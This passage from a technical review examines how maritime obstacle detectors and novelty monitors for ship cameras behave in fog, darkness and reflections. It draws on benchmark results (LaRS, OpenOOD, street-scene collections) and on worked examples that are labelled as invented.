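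Training on more varied images still helped. A network trained on the extended collection plus 549 river images reached an F1 score of 61%, compared with 73% after training on *LaRS* itself. F1 combines the share of obstacles found with the share of reported obstacles that are real, and is low if either is low. Part of the gap may be due to size, because the *LaRS* training set is larger than the other two combined.

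### Scores by condition

Annotators gave each of the 4,006 frames in *LaRS* labels from a list of 19, covering the type of water, the light, the strength of reflections, the roughness of the surface and conditions such as rain or a dirty lens. Žust and colleagues could therefore compare the networks' F1 scores for each label.

In the 2023 results, the networks scored slightly higher at dusk than by day, but substantially lower at night. The drop at night was smaller for WaSR-T, which also uses the preceding frames. Strong reflections lowered the scores a great deal, while moderate ones had little effect. Among the other conditions, scores were highest with sun glitter, fog and wakes, and lowest with rain, dirty lenses, and plants or debris in the water.

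The good scores in fog are surprising, given how much contrast fog removes. One likely reason is that annotators can label only what they can see. If fog completely hides a boat, the frame has no label for it, and a network loses no points for failing to detect it. The score measures how well networks find the obstacles that are still visible, so it can stay high even as fog hides more obstacles.

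The label also applies to the whole frame, so a frame labelled for glitter may have the glare on one side and the only boat on the other.

Later contests tested better networks on the same images. In the 2024 round, Kiefer and colleagues found that the leading entries beat K-Net in most conditions, particularly in heavy reflections, fog and debris. Still, *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (Yalcin and Ekenel, 2024) reports that F1 fell from 80% in moderately reflective scenes to below 40% in highly reflective ones.

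Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025) report further gains in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*. The winner reached an F1 of 85% over all conditions, up from about 80% the year before, and the top three entries again improved most in heavy reflections, fog and debris. The runner-up did best in many of the hard conditions, including night, rain and fog. It had trained mainly on another collection of water scenes before *LaRS*, which may have helped.

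These rankings are based on few images. Night, rain and fog each make up less than 5% of the frames. If the same share holds among the 1,203 test images, each condition has at most about 60. In the 2025 contest on panoptic segmentation, which also classifies each obstacle, results in those conditions often differed from the overall trend.

The 2026 contest on *LaRS* scored entries by panoptic quality, which multiplies a score for how closely the outlines of correctly found objects match the labels by a score that falls with every missed or invented object. The winning network scored 53.5 out of 100 overall, below the 57.3 of PanSR, a specialised network that the organisers entered for comparison. But it beat PanSR at night and in overexposed scenes, heavy reflections, rain, fog and debris. The runner-up scored only 48.3 overall but also beat PanSR at night and in heavy reflections.

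Both entries use DINOv3 as their backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into features for the later stages. DINOv3 was pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and Kiefer and colleagues take the 2026 results as a sign that such pretraining makes networks more robust in difficult conditions. The comparison with PanSR does not isolate the effect of the backbone, since the networks differ in other ways. The organisers' baseline is a closer match to the winner, with the same basic design but a more ordinary backbone, and it scored 41.4. Images of rare objects also appeared more often in the winner's training, so the backbone may not account for the whole 12-point difference.

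The gain has not yet clearly carried over to the small computers that many boats would use. The 2026 contest for such computers required networks to process at least 30 images a second. The winner also had a backbone pretrained with DINOv3, but its F1 was 66%, slightly below the previous year's winner, at 67%. The older network was still better in many difficult conditions, while the new one was better when there were no reflections. By comparison, the full-size network that reached 85% in 2025 processed fewer than two images a second on a powerful graphics card.

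### The same picture with and without reflections

Networks score worse on frames with heavy reflections, but the reflections may not be the only cause. Žust and colleagues point out that rivers have both more reflections and more varied backgrounds. They also chose some *LaRS* frames because an existing network had labelled reflections as obstacles in them, so those frames are bound to look difficult.

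Yalcin and Ekenel avoided these problems by changing only the reflections. They collected 152 photographs of boats on reflective water from Wikimedia Commons, a public image library, and marked the 490 boats in them. In a copy of each photograph, they replaced the reflections with plain water using an inpainting program, which fills a chosen area with plausible new content. They then ran eight detectors on both sets. All eight had been trained to recognise boats on a general collection of photographs and received no further training.

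The table gives mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. A detector scores highly if it finds most of the boats, draws tight boxes around them, and assigns higher confidence to real boats than to false detections.

| Detector | With reflections | Reflections removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1 | 31.4 | +8.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 28.8 | 38.4 | +9.6 |
| HTC | 31.3 | 39.3 | +8.0 |
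| DetectoRS | 45.0 | 46.2 | +1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 20.8 | 26.8 | +6.0 |
| YOLOF | 24.3 | 33.8 | +9.5 |
| YOLOX | 36.6 | 42.1 | +5.5 |
| Co-DETR | 60.1 | 58.3 | −1.8 |

Removing the reflections improved seven detectors. Some of their errors had been boxes around a reflection alone, and others had been boxes stretched downwards to cover both a boat and its reflection. The results for Faster R-CNN show the second kind. When a box needed to overlap a boat by only half, removing the reflections raised the number of correct boxes from 390 to 404. When the required overlap was three quarters, the number rose from 169 to 244. The detector had already found most of these boats, but the reflections had distorted its estimate of where they ended. For a ship, a stretched box is a smaller problem than a detection of a boat that isn't there, but it makes the boat seem closer if the software estimates distance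 from the bottom of the box.

Most of the false boxes had nothing to do with reflections. Removing reflections cut the number of false boxes Faster R-CNN produced from 7,571 to 6,958. These totals are very high because Yalcin and Ekenel counted every box, however low its confidence.

Co-DETR, the best of the eight detectors, scored slightly worse after reflections were removed. Its false boxes fell by about 12%, so it too had been drawing boxes around reflections, but it also lost some correct boxes under the strictest overlap requirements. Yalcin and Ekenel suspect the inpainting, which sometimes extended a hull down into the space where the reflection had been. This would have little effect on a detector that draws loose boxes, but Co-DETR's highest-confidence boxes overlapped the marked boats by 88% on average, compared with 54% to 75% for the others.

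To check this explanation, they repeated the test with a second inpainting program. Co-DETR's score at the three-quarters overlap rose from 61.8 to 63.6, closer to its 65.2 on the original photographs. Its overall score did not recover, so the explanation is plausible but not proven. If it is right, the same flaw probably lowered the scores of the other seven detectors too, and reflections reduce their scores somewhat more than the table shows.

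Yalcin and Ekenel trained Faster R-CNN further on the boat scenes in *LaRS*, and it still scored 4 points higher without the reflections. Larger backbones reduced the gain from 8.8 points to 5.1, which fits the later contest results. Yalcin and Ekenel also propose a filter that removes detections on reflections.

The experiment is limited as evidence about ships because its photographs came from a search for words such as "boat" and "reflection". About 70% of the boats in them are large, and they include no buoys or containers. The detectors also date from 2024 or before. The 2025 and 2026 contests tested newer networks in heavy reflections, but on labelled frames, so they cannot show how much of the remaining loss the reflections cause.

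Paired images could do the same for fog, and they would solve the problem of the hidden boats. An engineer could take a clear photograph with every boat marked, estimate the distance to each part of the scene, and calculate a foggy copy with the haze equation. The copy would keep all the marks, even for boats completely hidden by the fog, so the test would count those boats as missed. Pairs would also show whether a novelty monitor was reacting to fog or to an object, because both images contain the same objects.

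A calculated image may lack something that real weather has, or contain traces of the editing, as the inpainted hulls apparently did. Baek and colleagues avoided this in the laboratory by photographing the same screen under different real lighting, but the sea doesn't stay still while the weather changes. A fixed camera in a harbour could record the same quay in sunshine and fog, though the boats would have moved in between. Liu and colleagues describe methods that learn from such matched pairs of real images, but most work on generating weather in images concerns roads.

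## Why one novelty score reacts to both changes, and what that costs

A novelty score usually measures how well an image matches the known classes, and fog can weaken that match as much as an unknown object does.

### Three common scores

A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers called features, f. Each feature measures how strongly the image contains some pattern the network learnt in training, such as a row of windows. The last stage multiplies the features by learnt weights and adds the results to get one number per class, called a logit. A classifier with K classes has logits z₁ to z_K, and K is seven for the Danish ferry classifier.

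The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that is higher for less familiar images:

softmax score = 1 − max p_k

The energy score takes the natural logarithm of the sum under the line and reverses its sign:

energy score = −log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

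The energy score is roughly the negative of the largest logit, because that logit dominates the sum in its formula. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so if every logit falls by 5, the softmax score stays the same but the energy score rises by 5.

Distance scores use the features instead of the logits. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers first calculate the average features of the training images in each class, μ_c. They also calculate a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual spread:

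distance score = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

A simpler version, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), uses the distance to the k-th closest training image.

None of the formulas contains a term for whether the object belongs to a known class. Li and colleagues argue that softmax and energy measure how unsure the network is about which label to give, and that distance measures how unusual the features are. They showed this with ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several known objects, which networks are unsure how to label. The scores separated these from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A ship's camera would produce the same kind of image when a tug passes in front of a ferry.

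### How fog and darkness raise the scores

The first stage of a typical network contains filters that respond to differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Fog reduces these differences. For a ferry 500 metres away in 2 km visibility, the filters respond to the edge of the hull at about 38% of their usual strength. Fog also adds an even layer of light, but this doesn't change the response because adding the same amount to neighbouring pixels leaves the difference between them unchanged.

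Later stages combine the weakened responses into larger patterns. Many networks set a response to zero if it falls below a learnt level, so a faint row of windows may produce no response. The final features then shrink, and so does the logit for "commercial vessel".

A container on a clear day produces a similar result for a different reason. Its edges are sharp, but it has few of the patterns the network learnt for vessels. Its straight, dark side may resemble part of a hull, but nothing in the image matches a vessel's windows.

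In an invented example, a ferry on a clear day has a logit of 8 for commercial vessel, 3 for leisure craft and 0 for the other five classes. Fog reduces its features, and therefore its logits, to 40% of their clear-day values. The container has a logit of 3 for commercial vessel, 2 for leisure craft and 0 for the rest.

For the distance score, suppose there are only two features, one for windows and one for hull shape. Commercial vessels average (10, 8), each feature has a usual spread of 1, and the two vary independently. The clear ferry is at (11, 8), the foggy ferry at (4.4, 3.2) and the container at (4, 4).

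| Invented image | Softmax score | Energy score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry on a clear day | 0.01 | −8.0 | 1 |
| Ferry in fog | 0.25 | −3.5 | 54 |
| Container on a clear day | 0.38 | −3.5 | 52 |

No useful threshold on energy or distance would flag the container and accept the foggy ferry. A softmax threshold of 0.3 would, but only by a small margin. If the ferry were about 600 metres away, it would keep only 30% of its contrast and its softmax score would be 0.40, higher than the container's.

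Darkness on its own also reduces contrast, and the logits move closer together. A real camera compensates by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal, but amplification also strengthens the noise. The filters then respond to the noise as well as to the ship, which moves the features away from those of daytime images.

Real features do not all shrink by the same factor, and the evidence that they shrink is mixed. Wang and colleagues found larger features for known images than for unfamiliar ones, on small everyday pictures and on photographs of birds. They suggested that this is why the energy score performed well in their tests. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares the features in order of strength. The strongest features were weaker for unfamiliar images in a small network, but stronger in a larger network trained on ImageNet. The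 pattern seems to depend more on the network than on the images, so an engineer cannot assume that fog will raise every score in every system.

Yang and colleagues found that novelty scores respond to appearance even in untrained networks. For a network with random weights, no image is more familiar than another, so a sound score should have an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.5 for new kinds of object, but blurred images scored as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Fog removes fine detail much as blur does, while a night image is noisier, so before training the two could push a score in opposite directions. Training can change this, but part of the response to appearance comes from how the network and the score process any image.

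### New objects compared with a new look

To measure how strongly scores react to each kind of change, Yang and colleagues needed images of new objects in a familiar style. Their classifiers were trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, so they took the new objects from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection gathered in the same way. After cleaning, the set had 31,807 images.

They used three sets of images of known objects to test changes in appearance. ImageNet-C adds digital noise, blur, weather effects and other damage to the original photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, cartoons and other renderings, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. They tested nine scores on 13 networks and averaged the results.

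The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing new objects from each set of known objects. A value below 0.5 means the known objects usually had higher novelty scores than the new ones.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs | Renderings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
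| KNN distance | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

On clean photographs, softmax and energy separated new objects from known ones fairly well. Once the photographs of known objects were damaged, both did little better than chance. Both distance scores ranked damaged photographs of known objects as more novel than clean photographs of new ones.

Some of these alarms would be justified, because damage also causes classifiers to make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues looked separately at images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Of these, with each threshold set to catch 75% of the new objects, the softmax monitor rejected 18% of the ordinary photographs and 54% of the damaged ones. The figures were 19% and 67% for energy, and 58% and 92% for KNN. If the same held for ship images, more than half of the foggy ferries that the classifier had identified correctly would set off an alarm.

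Renderings might simply be further from the training images than the new objects. To check, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, then compared renderings and new objects at similar distances. Energy still detected the renderings more readily, by a statistically significant margin. The difference was not significant for softmax, which suggests that softmax, the oldest and simplest score, is also the least sensitive to appearance.

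Even a slight zoom can make a known object score as less familiar. Yang and colleagues zoomed a photograph of an ostrich whose energy score had ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the new-object images. Afterwards it ranked as more familiar than only about 84% of them, though the classifier still recognised an ostrich with 98% confidence.

Wang and colleagues found a weaker response to damage when they measured how well the energy score distinguished each kind of change from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The AUROC was 0.68 for damaged photographs, 0.87 for renderings and 0.75 to 0.80 for new classes. Renderings again stood out more than new classes, but damaged photographs stood out less. ImageNet-C has five levels of damage, so the mix of mild and severe images could explain part of the disagreement. Its figures also average weather with noise, blur and other damage, so neither result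 measures the effect of fog alone.

### Standard and full-spectrum tests

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the same methods on standard and full-spectrum tests in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared test suite for novelty monitors. The standard ImageNet test compares 45,000 ordinary photographs of known objects with several collections of new ones. The full-spectrum test keeps the new objects but adds images of known objects from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 (newly gathered photographs of the same classes).

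The AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points on the harder collections of new objects. Softmax's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on these collections and from 0.85 to 0.72 on the easier ones. A method that first sorts objects into broad groups had the smallest drop on the harder collections, from 0.73 to 0.66.

The scores do much worse on the added images than these averages suggest. About half of the known images in the full-spectrum test are altered. On the harder collections, energy's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, so its AUROC on the altered half alone must have been about 0.4. The typical altered photograph of a known object therefore got a higher novelty score than the typical new object, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

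*Ranked Activation Shift* gives further results from the same suite, averaged over all five collections of new objects. The last row is that paper's new method, which adjusts the features towards the average pattern for the training images before calculating the energy.

| Score | AUROC, standard | AUROC, full-spectrum | FPR95, standard | FPR95, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.82 | 0.68 | 57% | 72% |
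| Energy | 0.84 | 0.67 | 50% | 69% |
| KNN distance | 0.83 | 0.66 | 49% | 67% |
| Ranked activation shift | 0.87 | 0.70 | 41% | 62% |

The 2026 method was better than the older scores on both tests, but its AUROC fell by about as much as theirs when altered images were added.

*OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a separate benchmark, reports the same weakness in images of the Earth from above. Detection performance fell by about 20–30% when the known images were newly sampled, and by about 30–40% when the type of image changed. Detectors labelled many familiar scenes as unfamiliar. These changes are closer to a ship's problem than paintings and sketches are, because they affect how a camera or sensor records the same kinds of things.

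The results also cast doubt on some apparent progress. *COOkeD* (2025) notes that some test collections are easier partly because their style also differs. When Yang and colleagues measured this effect, energy's AUROC was 3 percentage points higher than softmax's on a collection from another source, but only 0.1 points higher on their own collection, which had a matching style.

No comparable study has shown that the common scores ignore appearance. Newer papers disagree mainly about whether reacting to appearance is a fault. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that monitors should flag covariate shift too. In its experiments, monitors tuned to detect new classes also improved at flagging known classes under changed conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also treats both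 new classes and covariate shift as detection targets.

That carry-over helps a monitor meant to warn of any unfamiliar input, but if the monitor is meant to find containers, better detection of new objects may bring more alarms in fog.

### An invented monitor in fog

This example uses invented numbers to show the problems the overlap causes on a voyage. On a clear day, the scores of frames with only known objects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of frames with an unknown object have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The monitor makes one decision every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour.

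With a threshold of 1.645, 5% of the frames without an unknown object set off an alarm, which amounts to 18 false alarms an hour. The monitor flags 91% of the frames with an unknown object. Its AUROC is 0.98, far higher than that of any monitor in the ImageNet tests.

Now fog adds 1.5 to the score of every known frame. The threshold is 0.145 above the new mean, so 44% of these frames set off an alarm. That is 159 false alarms an hour, or one every 23 seconds, more than any crew could check properly.

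The designer can raise the threshold by the same 1.5, to 3.145. False alarms in fog fall back to 5%, but on a clear day the monitor catches only 44% of the frames with an unknown object. A threshold between the original and 3.145 causes some extra false alarms in fog and some extra missed objects on clear days.

| Threshold | False alarms an hour, clear | False alarms an hour, fog | Unknown objects caught, clear |
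|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 18 | 159 | 91% |
| 2.4 | 3 | 66 | 73% |
| 3.145 | 0.3 | 18 | 44% |

A system that detects fog could use the higher threshold only in fog. This would work well if fog also raised the scores of unknown objects by 1.5, but it may lower them by hiding the objects. A foggy frame in which a container has faded into the background looks like any other foggy frame.

The example favors the monitor because fog shifts the scores of known frames only half as far as an unknown object does. If we fit the same pair of normal curves to the energy results from Yang and colleagues, new objects score about 1.2 standard deviations above ordinary known ones, and damaged photographs of known objects score about 1.1 above them. At those values, a threshold can barely separate the two.

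### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks usually contain large numbers of unknown objects, but a ship rarely meets one. Suppose the invented ship meets one unknown object every 100 hours and has it in view for five minutes. Then 30 of the monitor's 36,000 decisions in that time involve an unknown object. On clear days the monitor detects the object in about 27 of those frames. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 35,970 frames, or about 1,800, so only about 1.5% of its alarms are real.

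The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = dπ / [dπ + a(1 − π)]

Here d is the detection rate, a is the false-alarm rate, and π is the share of decisions that involve an unknown object (1 in 1,200). If the whole voyage were in fog and the unknown object's scores stayed the same, a would rise to 44% and only about one alarm in 580 would be real. To make half the alarms real in clear weather, the designer would need a threshold of about 3.45, which would catch only a third of the frames with an unknown object.

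AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common unknown objects are. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) does, since precision is the share of alarms that are real. *Ranked Activation Shift* reports OpenOOD results in which softmax had an AUROC of 0.72 and an AUPR of 0.70 against a collection of 49,000 new-object images. Against a collection of only 5,879, its AUROC rose to 0.80 but its AUPR fell to 0.31. Even in the second test, unknown objects made up more than a tenth of the images, about 140 times their share on the invented ship.

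### Frames that resemble one another

The hourly figures are average numbers of false alarms. Successive frames are far from independent, since a ferry that looks strange at noon will look much the same 10 seconds later. This bunches the false alarms together without changing the average. One ship in fog may set off dozens in a row, followed by a long quiet period.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to respond only when several alarms come in a row. If the invented scores were independent from frame to frame, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the clear-weather rate from 18 an hour to about one every 22 hours. In fog it would still leave 31 an hour, because the fog raises every score. If each score instead stayed nearly the same from one frame to the next, the rule would remove hardly any false alarms, even on clear days. The rule works best against brief disturbances such as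 a flash of sun glitter.

Correlation between frames also affects how much extra frames improve detection. At the threshold of 3.145, the monitor misses an unknown object in 56% of clear frames. Over 30 independent frames, it would almost certainly catch the object at least once. If all 30 had the same score, the chance of missing it in every frame would still be 56%. A real container would fall between these two cases, since its angle and distance change as the ship approaches.

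Long videos therefore provide less evidence than their number of frames suggests. Suppose that successive scores have a correlation of 0.9, which shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. An hour of video with 360 frames then gives an average score only about as precise as 19 independent frames would. A test that treated all 360 as independent would make the monitor's error rates look much more certain than they are.

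### When the monitor tolerates too much

Engineers can reduce alarms in fog by making the system treat more variation as normal, but this can hide unknown objects. In the invented distance-score example, suppose adding foggy ferries to the training images moves the average features for commercial vessels to (7, 5.6) and increases the usual spread from 1 to 3. The foggy ferry's score falls from 54 to 1.4, so it no longer sets off an alarm. The container's score falls from 52 to 1.3, slightly lower than the ferry's, so it does not set off an alarm either.

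A full covariance matrix can stretch the accepted region mainly in the direction in which fog moves a ferry's features. This would help if the container differed from vessels in some other direction, because it would still stand out. In this example it hardly differs in any other direction, because its few matching patterns put its features almost exactly where a half-hidden ferry's would be.

Small objects are especially easy to miss. A distant container may cover 20 pixels in a frame of about two million. If every pixel counts equally in training, classifying all 20 as water adds almost nothing to the network's total error. Flecks of foam and flashes of sunlight are about the same size, and annotators label thousands of them as water, so the network can reduce its error by learning to classify any small bright or dark patch as water.

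The same imbalance affects a monitor that averages novelty over the whole image. If fog raises the score of every pixel by 1.5, the average also rises by 1.5. A container that raises the scores of 20 pixels by 3 increases the average by only about 0.00003. Scoring smaller regions avoids much of this problem, provided the regions are not much larger than the object. Requiring several alarms in a row can bring the problem back, since swell may hide the container in every second or third frame.

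Tolerance does not always reduce detection in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, a training method that blends each photograph with altered copies of itself. With the softmax score, the standard AUROC on the harder new objects rose from 0.76 to 0.77, and the full-spectrum AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.63. Another training method, which changed the style of the photographs, reduced the standard AUROC from 0.83 to 0.81 on a smaller set of 200 classes. The objects in these photographs are mostly large, so the results are weak evidence about a container that covers 20 pixels.

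Li and colleagues trained a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. This improved its detection of most new classes, but reduced its accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. On a ship, such a network might be more likely to flag the container but less able to recognise the ferry in fog.

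## Scores and training that discount appearance

A monitor needs some measure of the fog itself to ignore fog without also ignoring containers. Researchers have built several methods for measuring it, but they developed them on handwritten digits, everyday photographs, X-rays and especially street scenes, so any conclusions about ships are inferences.

### Subtracting the style from the score

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced the full-spectrum test and SEM, a score designed for it. SEM estimates how unusual an image's features are and subtracts a separate estimate of how unusual its style is. Style means qualities such as contrast and texture that an image can have regardless of what it shows.

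The network's final features, x, mix the content of an image, xₛ, with its style, xₙ. SEM assumes that content and style vary independently, so that p(x) = p(xₛ) × p(xₙ). Dividing by the probability of the style then leaves only the content:

SEM = log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

A high value means familiar content, so a novelty score would reverse the sign.

SEM computes the style from the network's first layer, as the mean and standard deviation of each filter's responses across the image. Fog weakens the responses at edges, so it should lower the standard deviations for a ferry and a container alike. To turn features into probabilities, SEM fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training images, with three components for the style and one per class for the final features.

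These invented numbers show how the subtraction should work:

| Invented image | log p(x) | log p(xₙ) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry on a clear day | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ferry in fog | −9 | −7 | −2 |
| Container on a clear day | −9 | −1 | −8 |

The foggy ferry and the container look equally unusual in the final features alone. Most of the ferry's strangeness comes from the fog, while the container's style is ordinary, so only the container stands out after the subtraction.

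Yang, Zhou and Liu built three tests, each including known classes of image in a changed style. In the first, a network learnt handwritten digits, then had to accept digits from other sources, including photographed house numbers, and flag letters and clothes as unknown. The second used small photographs of ten kinds of object. For the third, they trained on chest X-rays from one Spanish region and used chest X-rays from two other sources for the changed style. The unknown images in that test included bone X-rays and CT scans. The table gives the AUROC for unknown images that resemble the training images and for those that look very different.

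| Test | Unknown images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | similar | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Digits | very different | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Objects | similar | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Objects | very different | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Chest X-rays | similar | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | very different | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

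SEM gained most where the unknown images resembled the training images. The X-ray result is the closest to the ship-camera problem, because the same kind of subject came from different machines. But it rests on only 375 chest X-rays from the other sources, and SEM's lead on the object photographs was small.

Subtracting the style also contributes less to the gain than the formula suggests. On the digits, fitting the mixture to the final features without a style term gave an AUROC of 0.87 for similar unknown images and 0.61 for very different ones. Subtracting the style raised these to 0.88 and 0.70, so it helped mainly with the very different images, which were easy to tell apart by eye.

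SEM does badly when an unknown image also has an unfamiliar style, because the subtraction cancels evidence the monitor needed. On a standard digits test that included no known images in a changed style, SEM's AUROC for photographs of textures was 0.77, while the energy score's was 0.999. The style term alone scored at least 0.997 on all six collections of unknown images in that test. A monitor could therefore pass this test without any information about content, which is a good argument for full-spectrum tests such as the later ImageNet one in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

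The independence assumption is probably the weak point at sea. If content and style are linked, the ratio p(x)/p(xₙ) is the probability of the content given the style. Suppose nearly all the night images in a ship's training set show brightly lit ferries near a port. A sailing boat at night would then get a high novelty score, even though the system was trained on images of sailing boats and images taken at night.

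Fog reduces the contrast of a distant vessel more than that of a near one, but the first layer's averages cover the whole frame. A monitor that scored each vessel separately but subtracted the same style term from both scores would correct too much for the near vessel and too little for the distant one. Calculating the style for each region would avoid this, but a distant container covers only about 20 pixels, so its style and content would both come from those same pixels.

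### Street scenes as a testing ground

A digit fills its picture, but a street or sea view contains many things at once. Research on driving cameras therefore gives every pixel its own novelty score. The networks usually learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street images with 19 labelled classes and no fog, rain, snow or night scenes. Researchers then test them on other collections that contain unknown objects:

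| Collection | Test images | Unknown objects | Change in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 | 37 kinds of real obstacle | slight |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 | objects pasted into street images | none |
| Fishyscapes Static-C | 30 | the same | artificial fog, colour changes and blur |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | real animals, rocks and cones | varied roads, weather and viewpoints |
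| SMIYC RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | real and varied | varied surroundings |
| SMIYC RoadObstacle21 | 327 | real obstacles, often small | varied road surfaces, light and weather |
| ACDC-POC | 200 | painted in by an image generator | real fog, rain, snow and night |
| MUAD | 240 | computer-made animals and rubbish bins | computer-made, in scenes and objects |

In the results below, the false-alarm rate is FPR95 counted over pixels, and average precision summarises the precision–recall curve, as AUPR does.

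The collections are small, and only some test both changes at once. Fishyscapes Static has the same weakness as the clean digits test, since every image matches the training set in style.

### Training on scenes that change in both ways

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, found that training a network to label known things better tends to make it worse at detecting unknown objects, and vice versa. When they altered the colours, sharpness and framing of the training images, the network labelled known things in ACDC-POC slightly better, but its false-alarm rate for unknown objects rose from 56% to 73%. PEBAL, an earlier method that trains on objects pasted into street images, cut the false-alarm rate to 14% but labelled known things slightly worse.

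They proposed showing the network both changes in the same picture. They start with the label map of a Cityscapes image, which marks where the road, cars and buildings are, and paste in the outline of an object from outside the 19 classes. An image generator then draws a new photograph to fit the map, using a text prompt that names the object, one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night. Cars also come out in different colours and people in different clothes, which a simple weather filter could not do.

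The generator sometimes leaves the object out or draws something familiar instead. A separate program therefore outlines whatever the generator drew, and the image is acceptable only if that outline overlaps the intended one by at least 70%. A second check discards objects that a trained network recognises too confidently as a known class.

Training then adjusts a score, u, that starts as the energy score but has its own learnable weights. Write uₒ for the score of an unknown pixel, uᵢ for a known pixel in an original image and u_c for a known pixel in a generated one. The training penalty adds up three terms over many sets of pixels:

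max(λ₁ − (uₒ − uᵢ), 0) + max(λ₂ − (uₒ − u_c), 0) + max(λ₃ − (uᵢ − u_c), 0)

The first term is zero once an unknown pixel scores at least λ₁ above a known pixel from an original image, and the second applies the same rule to known pixels from generated images. The third compares each generated image only with its own original and lowers the score of known things whose appearance has changed.

One of their networks used margins of 10, 5 and 5. If a container scored 12, a clear ferry 0 and a foggy ferry 6, the first two terms would be zero and the third would be 5 − (0 − 6) = 11, so training would push the foggy ferry's score down. With the formula as written, this would continue until the foggy ferry scored 5 below the clear one, although the stated aim is a small gap between the two.

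The network must still label known things correctly, so training includes the usual penalty for wrong labels. For generated images, this penalty skips the 20% of pixels where the network does worst, because the generator often did not follow the label map there. Gao, Li and colleagues first train only the novelty score, then adjust the network's features as well.

The table shows results for one network design. RPL is another earlier method trained with unknown objects, and "simple combination" adds ordinary image alterations to such training. Overlap is the mean intersection over union across the known classes. Higher precision and overlap are better.

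| Training | ACDC-POC false alarms | ACDC-POC precision | ACDC-POC overlap | MUAD false alarms | MUAD precision | MUAD overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.5% | 3.9 | 46.9 | 72.8% | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Altered images only | 72.8% | 2.1 | 48.6 | 81.1% | 1.0 | 29.4 |
| PEBAL | 14.4% | 20.7 | 45.6 | 47.6% | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| RPL | 1.2% | 77.8 | 46.4 | 24.5% | 27.7 | 29.9 |
| Simple combination | 1.3% | 80.7 | 46.8 | 20.4% | 21.0 | 27.8 |
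| Generated scenes | 1.0% | 82.4 | 54.1 | 18.7% | 36.1 | 31.3 |

Generated scenes gave the best result for unknown objects on both collections, and the largest gain in labelling known things on ACDC-POC. That gain came mostly from images taken in bad light. At night the overlap was 35.4, compared with 24.4 for RPL. In fog it was 69.1, compared with 71.2 for RPL, and the two methods were almost equal at finding unknown objects. A second network design did improve in fog, so the evidence that generated weather helps with real fog is mixed.

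The generated images were not enough on their own. When Gao, Li and colleagues used them to train RPL with its original method, the false-alarm rate on one small set of road images rose from 7% to 24%. RPL's training relies on labels predicted by the original network, which are often wrong on scenes in bad weather. Combining the images with the new training method lowered the rate to 4%.

The 1% false-alarm rate on ACDC-POC may also be too optimistic. The photographs are real, but an image generator made the unknown objects, so the network might be reacting to traces the generator leaves. On RoadAnomaly, where the unknown objects are real, the same network had a false-alarm rate of 16%, though the images differ in other ways too. Even at 1%, about 20,000 known pixels in a frame of two million would be above the threshold, while a distant container might cover only 20. Some of those false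 alarms would form patches that a program could discard as too large or too brief, but others could be the same size as the container.

The method is attractive for ships because very few real photographs of floating containers exist and a generator could supply more. But Gao, Li and colleagues report that the generator fails most often on distant scenes, small objects and text, and a far-off container looks small. The rule that skips the worst 20% of pixels could make this problem worse at sea. If the network classifies a faint buoy as water, the buoy's pixels will be among those it gets most wrong, so training may skip the examples the network needs to learn from.

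### Adapting to the scene before scoring it

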